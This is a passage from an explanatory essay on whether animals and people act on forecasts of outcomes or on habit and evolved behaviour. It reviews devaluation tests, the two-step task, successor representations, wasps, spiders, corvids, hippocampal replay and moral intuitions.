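It can still learn something, because a press that produces nothing also counts as a reward of zero. The stored value would again fall from 10 to 8, 6.4 and 5.12. But this happens whichever food the experimenter has spoiled, so it should reduce pressing about equally in both groups. The difference between the groups is therefore better evidence than the fall in pressing.

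### Long training and habits

Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that rats with more training failed the test and kept pressing the lever for food they had learned to dislike. The usual interpretation is that pressing had become a habit, which the sight of the lever could trigger whether or not the rats wanted the food.

If that is right, whether the rat presses for the food can change over time. It may press because of a forecast early on and from habit later, and someone who saw only the pressing could not tell when the change happened. The historical view counts all of it as pressing for the food, since past deliveries of food explain the pressing throughout, while the internal requirement counts only the early pressing.

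In a 2009 study with 31 participants, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that long practice had the same effect on people. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits in people by training them for longer, and failed each time.

In one experiment, 74 students in Cambridge learned to press a foot pedal when a signal warned them of an unpleasant shock to the wrist. Some had six training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told each student that this wrist would receive no more shocks. Responses to the warning for that wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist. Longer training did not significantly affect how selective people were. The result was similar with loud noises instead of shocks, even for people who had practised on two separate days.

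Two of the attempts repeated Tricomi's procedure closely. In New York, 64 people who had fasted for six hours pressed keys to earn M&Ms and Fritos, for either one day or three. They then ate one of the snacks until they didn't want any more. The three-day group had pressed 8,642 times on average and the one-day group 1,897 times, but both groups adjusted about equally well, pressing less for the snack they had just filled up on than for the other. A parallel study in Amsterdam, with popcorn in place of Fritos, also didn't find the effect of training.

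These failures don't show that people lack habits. Three days is short compared with the years people spend using the same light switch or route to work. Participants also know they are in an experiment, and telling them that an electrode is off may prompt them to think about what they are doing. Later methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) moved the training to a game on people's phones and found that longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, although the more engaged players were more likely to stay flexible. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responses after about an hour in the laboratory, but it had to exclude around half of the participants in its first experiment and around 30 per cent after a change to the task.

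A failed devaluation test is also harder to interpret than a passed one. De Wit and colleagues point out that someone may keep responding because the habit is strong or because goal-directed control is weak. In the second case, she might accurately predict that responding will bring her nothing she wants, but respond anyway. Failing the test therefore shows only that she didn't act on a prediction.

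### The two-step task

A devaluation test gives one brief measurement per animal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a game that poses a similar problem on every round. Seventeen people played 201 rounds each. In each round, players first chose between two arbitrary Tibetan characters. One character led to, say, a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time, and the other did the reverse. On that screen, they chose between two more options, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so there was always something new to learn.

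Rounds with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose that a player picks the "pink" character, lands on blue and wins. Money followed her first choice, so a model-free learner would be more likely to make that choice again. A planner would be more likely to switch to the "blue" character, because she has learned that blue is better than she thought and that character leads there more often. If the best option on blue now seems to pay 60 per cent of the time and the best on pink 50 per cent, her estimated chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 with the "pink" character and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57 with the "blue" one.

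Daw and colleagues found signs of both model-free learning and planning. Players repeated their first choice more often after a win, as expected from model-free learning, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as expected from planning. In a fitted model that combined the two, the median weights were 61 per cent for model-free values and 39 per cent for model-based ones. Brain scans made it harder to treat the two as separate systems. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region previously associated with model-free prediction errors, also reflected model-based predictions, and more strongly in players whose choices were more model-based.

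Many later studies took the pattern after rare transitions as a sign of planning. But players, unlike Adams and Dickinson's rats, keep receiving rewards, so they have hundreds of rounds to learn a habit that produces the same pattern. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) used simulations to show that model-free strategies can "masquerade as being model-based" under certain conditions.

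One such habit is a rule like "If the last win came on blue, pick the character on the blue card." Model-free learning can strengthen this rule, because following it tends to be rewarded. After a win that followed a rare transition, a player following the rule switches, as a planner would. But the rule includes no prediction that the character will lead to blue. The player uses the place of the last win as a cue, much as a rat might use a light above a lever.

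A change to the game can separate planning from a learned rule that imitates it. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes a version in which the links between first choices and later states occasionally reverse. After a reversal, the old rule gives the wrong choice until the player learns a new one. A player who tracks the links still knows where the rewards are and can switch first choices to reach them. Even without such a rule, small changes to the game's design can make a purely model-free agent produce the supposed signature of planning, as Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) found in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*.

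People who plan can also look model-free. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, gave people more detailed instructions and found that their choices became mainly model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence. Using simulations and earlier data, they also argued that researchers could mistake a planner who misunderstands the game for someone who mixes planning and habit. In their commentary, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they report ample evidence that people often do misunderstand it. Suppose a player thinks a rare transition means the links have changed. After the "pink" character takes her to blue and she wins, she picks the same character again to get back to blue. Her choice looks like a habit, but she made it by predicting where it would lead.

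This leaves the 61 per cent figure in doubt. It is probably a poor guide to how much people plan in general, and it may partly reflect how well the experimenters explained the game. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant of human model-based action*. Some current versions of the game give players more help. In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control in daily life* (2026), players choose spaceships that fly to planets where aliens hand out treasure, and they know that each ship usually goes to one planet and sometimes to the other.

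A few sentences of instruction can give people a world model they might not have worked out in 200 rounds, which supports the idea that words extend planning. It doesn't show that the planning itself is verbal. Players in Daw's experiment had two seconds to make each choice, and nobody asked them for a reason.

A player can also know how the game works without planning. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) tracked people's computer mouse movements and found signs that they knew a task's structure even when they didn't use it to choose. They might have had little reason to use it, since *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) reports calculations showing that planning in the original two-step game doesn't make a player's choices more accurate. A player who chooses by habit may be able to plan but find that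 it isn't worth the effort.

The two-step task and the devaluation test may not measure the same thing. In an exploratory analysis from the phone-game study, model-free learning correlated with flexible behaviour after devaluation, not with habit, and model-based learning correlated with neither. If this result replicates, "model-free" and "habitual" don't refer to the same trait, though researchers have often used them as if they did.

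### Forecasts made in advance

So far, a learner has either stored a bare value or worked everything out from a world model. There is a well-studied possibility in between, the *successor representation*, which stores a forecast of where the learner will end up. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) credits the idea to Peter Dayan. For each place *s*, the learner stores how much time it can expect to spend in every other place *s′* if it starts at *s* and behaves as usual. Time further in the future counts for less. If M(s, s′) is that stored number and R(s′) is the reward at *s′*, then the value of being at *s* is:

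V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

*Reward Bases* (2024) gives a short derivation that shows what the learner saves and what it gives up. Let *r* list the rewards in every place, let T hold the probabilities of moving from each place to each other place in one step, and let γ, a number below 1, discount the future. The value of every place is the reward now, plus the discounted reward expected after one step, after two steps and so on:

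V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves *r* unchanged. A model-based learner stores T and does the long calculation when it chooses. A learner with a successor representation stores the whole bracket, M, as a table. When the rewards change, it multiplies M by the new rewards and gets the right answer at once. But changing a single link in T can make many entries in M wrong, and the learner corrects only the row for the place it has just left.

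Suppose a maze has two doors, each opening onto a corridor. The left corridor leads to sucrose worth 10, and the right one to pellets worth 6. A rat with a successor representation has stored, in effect, "left door: sucrose room" and "right door: pellet room". If the sucrose becomes worthless, the left door's value drops to 0 and the rat goes right. Suppose instead that the sucrose keeps its value, but the experimenter swaps the far ends of the corridors and lets the rat discover this by starting it halfway along each one. The rat should now go right to get the sucrose. But it goes left, because it has updated its predictions only for the corridors and still has "left door: sucrose room" stored.

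| Learner | What it stores | Sucrose made worthless | Corridors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | How good each door has been | Keeps going left | Keeps going left |
| Successor representation | Which room each door leads to in the end | Goes right | Keeps going left |
| Model-based | Each link from door to corridor to room | Goes right | Goes right |

Passing a devaluation test therefore shows that a rat has some expectation about what its action leads to and acts on that expectation, but not that the rat works out the outcome step by step. With a lever, these two abilities hardly differ, because only one step separates the press from the food. Tolman and Honzik's rats faced a maze with many steps, but they could also have relied on stored forecasts. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) models latent learning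 this way.

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that looked for the pattern in the middle row of the table. People first learned sequences that led to rewards. They then experienced only the last part of each sequence again, with either the rewards or the links changed, and the researchers tested whether their preferences at the starting point had changed to match. People adjusted better to new rewards than to new links, as expected if they were using stored forecasts. A perfect planner would have adjusted equally well to both. People did adjust somewhat to new links, which suggests that they were combining stored forecasts with some planning.

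Even this more careful test doesn't pick out a single process, because a planner that learns about links more slowly than about rewards would also do worse when the links change, even if it stored no long-range forecasts. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026), which gave a similar task to 130 low-risk drinkers, simulated a planner like this as one of the alternatives.

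People may also plan well before they act. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018), 24 people played a thief who learned which buildings were worth robbing, and then found that the later part of a route had changed. The study presents evidence that people update their plans during rest, by replaying what they have learned, before they face the choice again. Daw and colleagues similarly suggest that planning can train a habit, which stores the results so that the person can act on them later without planning again.

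It is hard to say whether such a person acts because of a predicted outcome. She acts as she does because of a forecast she made earlier, but she may not be making one now. If her aims changed this morning, she might carry on with yesterday's plan. The internal requirement doesn't specify when the forecast must occur or how many links it must cover, and a learner with a successor representation meets it only if it is interpreted loosely. For these cases, listing the changes an agent can respond to before any new experience of the task is more informative. A man who hears that the baker has run out of bread will probably stay at home. If he hears instead that the bridge on the way is closed, he may still set off by his usual road and remember the closure only when he reaches the river.

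## Do animals plan, or carry out behaviour that evolution selected?

Unlike the man at the river, who had crossed the bridge before, a spider building its first web has no earlier webs to learn from, so neither habit nor a forecast stored from experience can explain what it does. Either it hatches with some expectation about flies, or it builds without one and the explanation for why the web catches flies so well must lie outside the spider.

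### Aristotle's spiders

People asked this question long before the theory of natural selection. Aristotle wrote in *Physics* that animals make things "neither by art nor after inquiry or deliberation", and that this led people to ask whether spiders and ants work by intelligence or by something else. He was sure that swallows build nests and spiders make webs for a purpose. He thought plants also act for a purpose when they grow leaves to shade their fruit and send roots down for food.

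He was answering an argument that he connects with Empedocles, an earlier Greek philosopher. Rain doesn't fall in order to make the corn grow. Vapour rises, cools and comes down as water, and the corn happens to benefit. Teeth might be similar. Perhaps sharp ones simply have to come up at the front and broad ones at the back, and animals whose parts happened to suit them survived while the rest died out. Aristotle replied as follows:

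1. Teeth and other natural things come about in the same way always or nearly always.
2. The results of chance don't. Nobody calls frequent rain in winter a coincidence, though people do say that of frequent rain in summer.
3. Such things are either coincidences or for the sake of something.
4. So teeth come up for the sake of something.

The third step is the weak one, because animals may regularly grow useful teeth simply because their ancestors survived with such teeth and passed them on. That is neither a coincidence nor the work of anything that aimed at the result. Aristotle is unlikely to have considered this, since the argument he reports includes survival but not inheritance. His reasoning also seems to imply that winter rain falls for the sake of something, and scholars disagree about whether he accepted that.

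Aristotle is more persuasive about deliberation. He thinks it absurd to deny that there is a purpose just because we don't see anyone deliberating, since "art does not deliberate" either. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, he says, ships would grow by nature. This is close to Ryle's point about skilled people, and it works equally well against the verbal requirement. But it doesn't show whether the spider needs a forecast, because a shipbuilder who no longer thinks about each plank may still expect the ship to float, and someone once had to find out which shapes float.

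### How past consequences shape behaviour

Natural selection favoured spiders whose webs caught more flies, and no spider needed to know what a spiral is for. Suppose one spider in a thousand inherits a tendency to build a slightly tighter spiral. These spiders catch more flies and leave 10 per cent more surviving offspring than the others, and their offspring inherit the tendency. The ratio of tight-spiral spiders to the rest then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so it goes from 1:999 to about 1:1 in 73 generations.

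According to Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, calling a trait an adaptation means claiming that its advantage over the alternatives helped to produce it. He objects to treating selection as just some individuals having more offspring than others. A web that catches flies now isn't enough to establish that it is an adaptation for catching them. If the tight-spiral spiders had become common because a flood happened to drown the others, their webs would still catch flies well, but this success wouldn't explain why the spiders build them.

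Behaviour that evolution selected keeps producing its original benefit only while the conditions that made it beneficial last. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the example of birth control. In the past, people who wanted sex tended to have children, so selection favoured the desire. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children, but the desire persists because selection shaped it under the old conditions. Selection can't respond to contraception until some people have left more descendants than others.

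A woman taking the pill, by contrast, adjusts at once. She takes it because she predicts that sex without it could make her pregnant and because she prefers not to be. She looks ahead, which selection does not do, to avoid the outcome that selection had favoured.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example that sugar and fat keep tasting good to people who already eat too much of them. If taste worked to maximise fitness, someone eating too many calories and too few micronutrients might start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. The article quotes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers" because selection can't tailor an individual's behaviour to its situation.

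A chess program that loses because it misjudges positions is still choosing moves to win, since it stores its judgements and compares them. One could similarly reply that organisms maximise the fitness they *expect* and that their expectations are out of date, but nothing in a taste bud stores an estimate of future descendants. We also can't use the claim that organisms maximise expected fitness to predict what they will do if we can attribute any harmful behaviour to an outdated expectation. Biologists can still use it to work out which behaviour would have increased fitness in ancestral conditions.

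An animal can carry out an adaptation by planning, because evolution can select for the ability to plan. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection doesn't plan but eventually produced humans, who do. For a particular behaviour, the question is whether evolution selected the action itself or an ability to work out what to do.

### The goose that rolls nothing

When a greylag goose sees an egg beside her nest, she stretches out her neck, puts her beak over the egg and slowly rolls it back. She moves her beak from side to side to stop the egg from slipping away. The ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen found that if they quickly removed the egg while she was rolling it, she carried on. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* describes her continuing the rolling movement all the way back to the nest and then making the motion of tucking an egg under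 her, though the egg is gone.

Part of the movement is less rigid. The title of Lorenz and Tinbergen's paper, *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), distinguishes the fixed pattern from a *taxis*, an adjustment guided by something in the surroundings. The egg guides the goose's sideways movements, so when it is gone she draws her head straight back. She also checks the result, in a way. *Konrad Lorenz*, a textbook chapter, describes how, when the egg rolls away from her, she goes back to the nest, sees the egg still outside and repeats the whole movement.

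So the goose can finish a stroke without the egg, but she has to see it to begin another. If we assume she wants the egg in the nest, we correctly predict her second attempt but wrongly predict that she will stop when the egg disappears. Neither response requires a forecast, because the sight of an egg outside the nest might trigger the movement whether or not she expects it to bring the egg back. A goose that recognised in advance that rolling wouldn't work, and did something else, would be much better evidence of planning.

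### The wasp and the cricket

The digger wasp *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside briefly, then comes out and pulls it in as food for her young. In the usual story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again, and she does this every time the experimenter moves the cricket, forty times in one case. Dennett used the story repeatedly over three decades. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

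Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the experiment to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did report forty repetitions, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts, and that a third group behaved like the first. A 1931 introduction to biology told the story and, in the same paragraph, gave a contrary result from the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham. The engineer Dean Wooldridge probably took the story from that book, but his 1963 version left out the contrary result. Cognitive scientists then copied Wooldridge's version for decades.

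The results that Keijzer collects from Fabre and later researchers are much more mixed:

| Researchers | Wasps | What happened when they moved the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | Several colonies of yellow-winged *Sphex* | Some wasps repeated the visit for as long as he continued, while others soon dragged the cricket in |
| The Peckhams | One American *Sphex*, on three days | She dragged the prey straight in after about four repetitions on two days and seven on the other |
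| Gerard Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions before the wasp dragged the caterpillar in |
| Walter Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repetitions |
| Jane Brockmann | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the loop, 5 stopped searching for the prey and 4 didn't finish for other reasons |

Going back inside may be useful to the wasp. Some of Teschner's wasps used the burrow to turn round, so they had to learn a new way of turning before they could skip the visit. Brockmann thought that putting the prey back in position helped keep it from getting stuck as the wasp pulled it in. A wasp that repeated the visit 15 times in her experiment was following a procedure that usually works, but someone kept moving the prey.

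But a wasp that breaks the loop isn't necessarily planning either. Baerends suggested that an internal state makes a small group of movements available to the wasp, and that she can switch between them. She could do that without predicting what the new movement will do. Teschner's wasp number 91 had dug her burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times when she let go of it to turn round. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, dragged it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned. Her solution fits the problem well, but it came after six failures, so she could have been varying her grip until one happened to work.

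Keijzer suggests two reasons why the story outlived the evidence. The first is that people with opposing views can both use it. Those who think minds are special can present the wasp as a mere machine, and those who think minds are machines can use the wasp to suggest that we are machines too. The second is that people may judge quickly and intuitively what counts as an agent, and an animal stops looking like one when an experimenter seems to control it completely. If the second suggestion is right, the impression that the wasp is mindless reflects how people judge agency more than it reflects the wasp's abilities.

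Each female wasp that Baerends studied looks after several nests at once and brings caterpillars to each over several days. Before bringing more, she visits the nest without prey. Baerends also changed the contents of artificial plaster nests and showed that what she finds on this visit affects how much food she brings later that day and even the next day.

Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster studied similar behaviour on a heath in Surrey. According to the University of Cambridge, the wasps can remember where up to nine nests are and feed their offspring in order of age, which reduces the risk of starvation. A mother waits longer before returning to feed offspring that received more food earlier. The University of Exeter reports that mothers use this delay to start off other offspring. The mothers sometimes make mistakes, especially if they have many offspring or if one dies and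 the feeding order changes.

This is an impressive memory of what the wasp has done, but it doesn't require her to predict what will happen. A rule such as "go next to the oldest one that is due for food" would produce much the same schedule, even if she had no representation of a starving larva. To test whether she anticipates starvation, an experimenter would need to change how long the young can go without food and let her learn this outside her usual feeding round. If she then reordered her visits before any of her own young had died, the rule alone would not explain the change.

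### What behaviour is for

Even if the wasp never thinks about her larvae, it seems true that she stocks the burrow to feed them. The historical view explains how it can be. In "Functions" (1973), the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing X is to do Z when two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A spider's web passes this test. Spiders build webs because selection favoured webs for catching flies, and webs do catch flies. A heart's noise fails the first condition, since hearts make noise but aren't there because of it.

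Christopher Boorse, another philosopher, replied with a story in which gas from a leaking rubber hose knocks out a scientist before he can repair it. The leak continues because the gas has disabled the only person who would have fixed it. So the leak is there because it releases gas, and releasing gas is a consequence of the leak. By Wright's conditions, releasing gas is therefore the leak's function, which seems wrong.

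Ruth Millikan's account avoids this. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she ties what she calls *proper functions* to copying. Roughly, a web-building tendency has the function of catching flies if it descends from earlier tendencies of the same kind that were copied because they caught flies. The leak isn't a copy of anything, so it has no such function. Millikan's account also allows for failure, since a web in a place with no flies still has the function of catching them.

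Dennett calls the reasons behind such behaviour *free-floating rationales*. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, which leaves it all the food its foster parents bring. This reason is real in the sense that it explains why cuckoos do this, but it "floats" because nothing in the cuckoo has to represent it. No one knew the reason until biologists worked it out.

Both philosophers distinguish having a purpose from understanding it. Millikan used the wasp story to illustrate this. Keijzer quotes her as saying that the wasp seems not to understand the purpose of its own activity, and so can't tell when it has achieved that purpose. The wasps that broke out of the loop make this a poor example, but the distinction doesn't depend on it.

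The historical view does little to help us predict what an animal will do next. Imagine a spider assembled by chance this morning, identical to an ordinary one down to the last molecule. It would spin the same web and respond to the same changes, but on Millikan's account its web-building would have no function, because the spider has no ancestors. Ancestry helps explain why webs exist, except in this strange case, but we don't need to know a spider's ancestry to predict how it will react when we tear a hole in its web.

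### Could the wasp be part of something that plans?

Someone who wants to connect purpose with search could treat the wasp as one part of a larger agent that also includes the evolution of wasps. On this view, the search took place over millions of years, and the wasp merely carries out the behaviour it found. The search's "world model" was the environment where ancestral wasps lived.

This argument has some merit. A burrow well stocked with crickets is unlikely to arise by chance, so the information about what larvae need must have a source. But that information accumulates through selection only as wasps live and die, without any prediction beforehand that a poorly stocked burrow will fail. If the world can count as a world model, then anything that has learned from a mistake has one, and the distinction between trying an action and predicting its result disappears.

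The larger agent would also be very bad at responding to changes. When Fabre moved the cricket, only the individual wasp could respond in time. Evolution could respond only if naturalists moved crickets often enough, over enough generations, for wasps that skipped the visit to leave more young. The wasp and evolution also seem to have different goals, since "get the cricket inside" describes the wasp's behaviour much better than "leave more descendants" does. The proposal is right about where the wasp's competence comes from, but it doesn't help us predict a wasp any better than the historical view does.

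### Planning a detour

The jumping spider *Portia* is a more promising candidate for planning than a web-building spider. It hunts other spiders, often by a roundabout route. In experiments that Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson published in 1997, *Portia* could see prey from a raised starting point. Only one of two routes led to the prey, and to reach either, the spider had to climb down and lose sight of the prey. The spiders chose the route that led to the prey more often than the other, even when they first had to move away from the prey.

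A spider that headed for whatever it could see wouldn't manage these detours, and selection couldn't have prepared it for these particular walkways. In *Arthropod Intelligence?*, Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) count the detours as pre-planned and see them as evidence that *Portia* relies on internal representation. They also see evidence of internal representation in experiments where *Portia* sees something it didn't expect or has to escape from confinement. Jackson co-wrote the review, so it isn't an independent assessment of his experiments.

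Later research by Tarsitano and Richard Andrew suggested that the spider uses a fairly simple method. Before setting off, it looks along the routes, and its gaze tends to turn back when it meets a gap. It could find the start of an unbroken path this way without imagining the journey, and would then need only to remember where to go first. Even so, it would be choosing a route because of where it leads, before ever walking it, which is at least a modest form of planning. If the scanning procedure is innate, evolution selected the spider's way of choosing routes, but the spider still chooses each route itself.

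How much evidence we demand for planning depends partly on what we already expect. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* recommends choosing a null hypothesis, the assumption we keep unless the data count against it, based on what we already know about a species. *Portia* is a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, which behave in many different ways, and jumping spiders are among the arachnids with the largest brain regions for learning and memory. On this approach, we should expect complex cognition behind its flexible behaviour, but we still need experiments to test that expectation. For example, *Portia fimbriata* waits until the larger spider *Zosis genicularis* is busy wrapping an insect before it attacks. It may predict that a busy spider won't fight back, or it may have an inherited tendency to approach spiders making wrapping movements.

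### Breakfast for tomorrow

Western scrub-jays hide food and recover it later. Like web-building, this could help them later without their thinking about the future. Caroline Raby, Dean Alexis, Anthony Dickinson and Nicola Clayton therefore looked for a case in which the birds would have to use something they had learned. In their 2007 experiment, jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments, one where they always got breakfast and one where they never did. One evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave them pine nuts that they could hide in either compartment. The jays hid about three times as many in the one where they had gone without breakfast.

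The jays had learned which room left them hungry, but hiding food there had never yet given them breakfast, so, as in a devaluation test, past reward could not have strengthened the behaviour. They also had food available that evening, so they weren't just responding to hunger at the time. But they might have learned to associate one room with hunger, and hunger might make a jay hide more food without any thought of the next morning.

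In a second experiment, the jays got breakfast in both rooms, but always peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When they could hide both foods, they tended to put each one in the room where breakfast wouldn't include it. Hunger can't explain this, since neither room had left them hungry, but a general tendency to spread different foods around might. A jay that associated one room with peanuts could prefer to hide a different food there.

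### What the ravens may have learned

Ravens don't normally use tools in the wild, so planning with tools would be harder to explain as a special instinct. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath published an experiment with five ravens. The birds learned to open a box containing food by dropping in a particular stone. Later, when the box was gone, they could choose one object from a tray that held the stone and several useless objects. They usually took the stone and used it when the box came back 15 minutes later. They did much the same with a token they could exchange for food, and they also succeeded when they had to wait 17 hours. They often chose the useful object even when the tray also held a small piece of food they could eat at once.

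In a reply the same year, Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected that the birds had already used the stone and the token to get food. The birds could therefore have picked these objects because they had come to like them, regardless of what they expected to happen later.

Johan Lind turned this kind of explanation into a working model in 2018. Ordinary model-free learning stores values for actions. Lind's model also lets the things an animal encounters acquire value when something good follows them, which psychologists call *conditioned reinforcement*. In simplified form, the value *w* of an object changes as follows:

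w ← w + α(u + w′ − w)

Here u is the value of any food that comes next, w′ is the stored value of whatever else comes next, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the food in the box is worth 10 and α is 0.2. Each time the raven opens the box with the stone, the stone's value rises, from 0 to 2, then to 3.6, then to 4.88. The useless objects never lead to food, so their values stay at 0.

When the raven then sees the tray, it takes the stone because the stone has the highest value. It would choose a small piece of food worth 3 over the stone after one success with the box, but not after two. Its apparent self-control is then just a preference for the more valuable object. The raven also doesn't have to think about the box during the 17-hour delay, because it only has to use the stone when the box appears, as it has learned to do. Lind's simulated animals produced results similar to those of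 the real ravens.

The model doesn't prove that the ravens learned this way, but it means we can't tell from their choices whether they expected the box. Unlike planning, the model predicts that an animal choosing a tool for its stored value will pick it even when the next task requires a different tool or no task is coming.

In 2020, Markus Boeckle and colleagues, including Taylor and Suddendorf, tested something close to this with New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild. Each crow saw an apparatus containing food, was offered five objects five minutes later, and could reach the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows had previously earned food with more than one of these objects, because different apparatuses needed different tools. They chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had just seen, rather than the other tools or a less attractive piece of food.

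A single stored value for each tool can't produce this result, since the best tool changed with the task, but a more elaborate habit could. The crows had learned the order of events beforehand, so they might have picked up the rule "after seeing this apparatus, take that tool", much as a player of the two-step task can learn to use the place of the last win as a cue. They would still have to remember the apparatus for five minutes. The rule would fail if the crows saw one apparatus but had separately learned that another would replace it before they got there. If a crow took the tool for the replacement on its first try, it would be hard to explain how it did so without predicting the change.

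### Looking for the plan in the brain

Researchers can also look for forecasts in an animal's brain activity. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, each of which fires when a rat is in a particular place. Sometimes, while the rat is standing still, place cells fire in rapid sequence, as though the rat were running along a path. Researchers can work out the path by decoding which cells fire and when.

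In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded activity in the hippocampus of rats in an open arena two metres across, with 36 food wells. The rats alternated between looking for food in an unpredictable place and returning to a "home" well that stayed the same for the session. Before a rat set off for home, the sequences of activity in its hippocampus tended to run from its location towards the home well, and they matched the path it was about to take. This happened even when the rat had never run between those two points before. It had no earlier journey to replay, so its brain seems to have put the route together from a map, as we would expect from Tolman's idea.

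Anna Gillespie and colleagues found a different pattern in 2021, in rats that had to discover which arm of a maze currently provided a reward, keep returning to it, and search again when the reward moved. The replayed paths didn't reliably lead to the arm the rat was about to choose. They more often represented places where it had been rewarded before or that it hadn't visited for some time. The researchers concluded that replay helps preserve memories and isn't used to plan the next choice.

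The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had to find their way across open ground from changing starting points, while Gillespie's rats chose among a few corridors they knew well and may have had little need to work out a route. The hippocampus might produce plans in the first situation and rehearse memories in the second. Gillespie's results also raise a doubt about Pfeiffer and Foster's, because the home well in that experiment was both the rat's next destination and the place where it had repeatedly found food. A sequence leading there could be a memory of where the food was rather than a plan to go there.

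Recording more sequences won't fully settle this, since a sequence can match a rat's route without guiding it. A better experiment would interrupt the sequences that lead to one well but not those that lead to another. If the rat then lost its way to the first well but not the second, the sequences would be helping to guide its choice. The experimenter would also have to check that the rat still remembered where the first well was, since forgetting it would have the same effect.

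## Are moral intuitions concealed judgements about consequences?

A woman finds her sister's diary and feels that it would be wrong to read it. Perhaps she is predicting, too quickly to notice, that her sister would find out and be hurt. Or perhaps her mother scolded her for reading someone's diary when she was eight, and she has felt bad about the act ever since. There was a similar doubt about Pfeiffer and Foster's rats, whose brain activity could have been a plan to reach the food or a memory of having found it. Learning that her sister could never find out should weaken the woman's feeling if it depends on a prediction of hurt, but not if it is about the act itself.

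### Condemning a harmless act

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, tells a story about incest without the usual bad consequences. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday together, decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately call it wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception, and then emotional harm, which the story also rules out. Many eventually say they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is.

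Haidt, a psychologist, concludes that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards, when someone has to defend the judgement. He cites interviews with Americans and Brazilians about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or eating a pet dog that has died. Most people agreed nobody was hurt but usually called the acts wrong anyway. Their judgements depended more on how much it would bother them to watch the acts than on how much harm they thought the acts did.

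This is good evidence that people don't reach such verdicts by reasoning in words about harm. But Haidt's theory is mainly about whether intuition or reasoning comes first, and it leaves open what the intuition responds to. The woman with the diary could have her intuition before she does any reasoning, and that intuition could still be based on a prediction of her sister's reaction.

People may also not believe the story. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman reported in 2015 that many readers doubted that sex between the siblings would do no harm. *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), by the philosopher Peter Railton, raises a related problem. It imagines siblings who play Russian roulette for fun and come out unhurt. We would still condemn them for taking a terrible risk. People might similarly condemn Julie and Mark for risking their relationship, even if they can't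 give that as their reason. This reply works well for the siblings but less well for the flag, since it is hard to say what anyone risks by cleaning a toilet with one.

### The trolley and the footbridge

Joshua Greene, another psychologist, developed the best-known theory that separates concern for outcomes from moral feeling. It draws on two imaginary cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of flipping the switch. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. Most people disapprove of pushing him, although this would also kill one person and save five.

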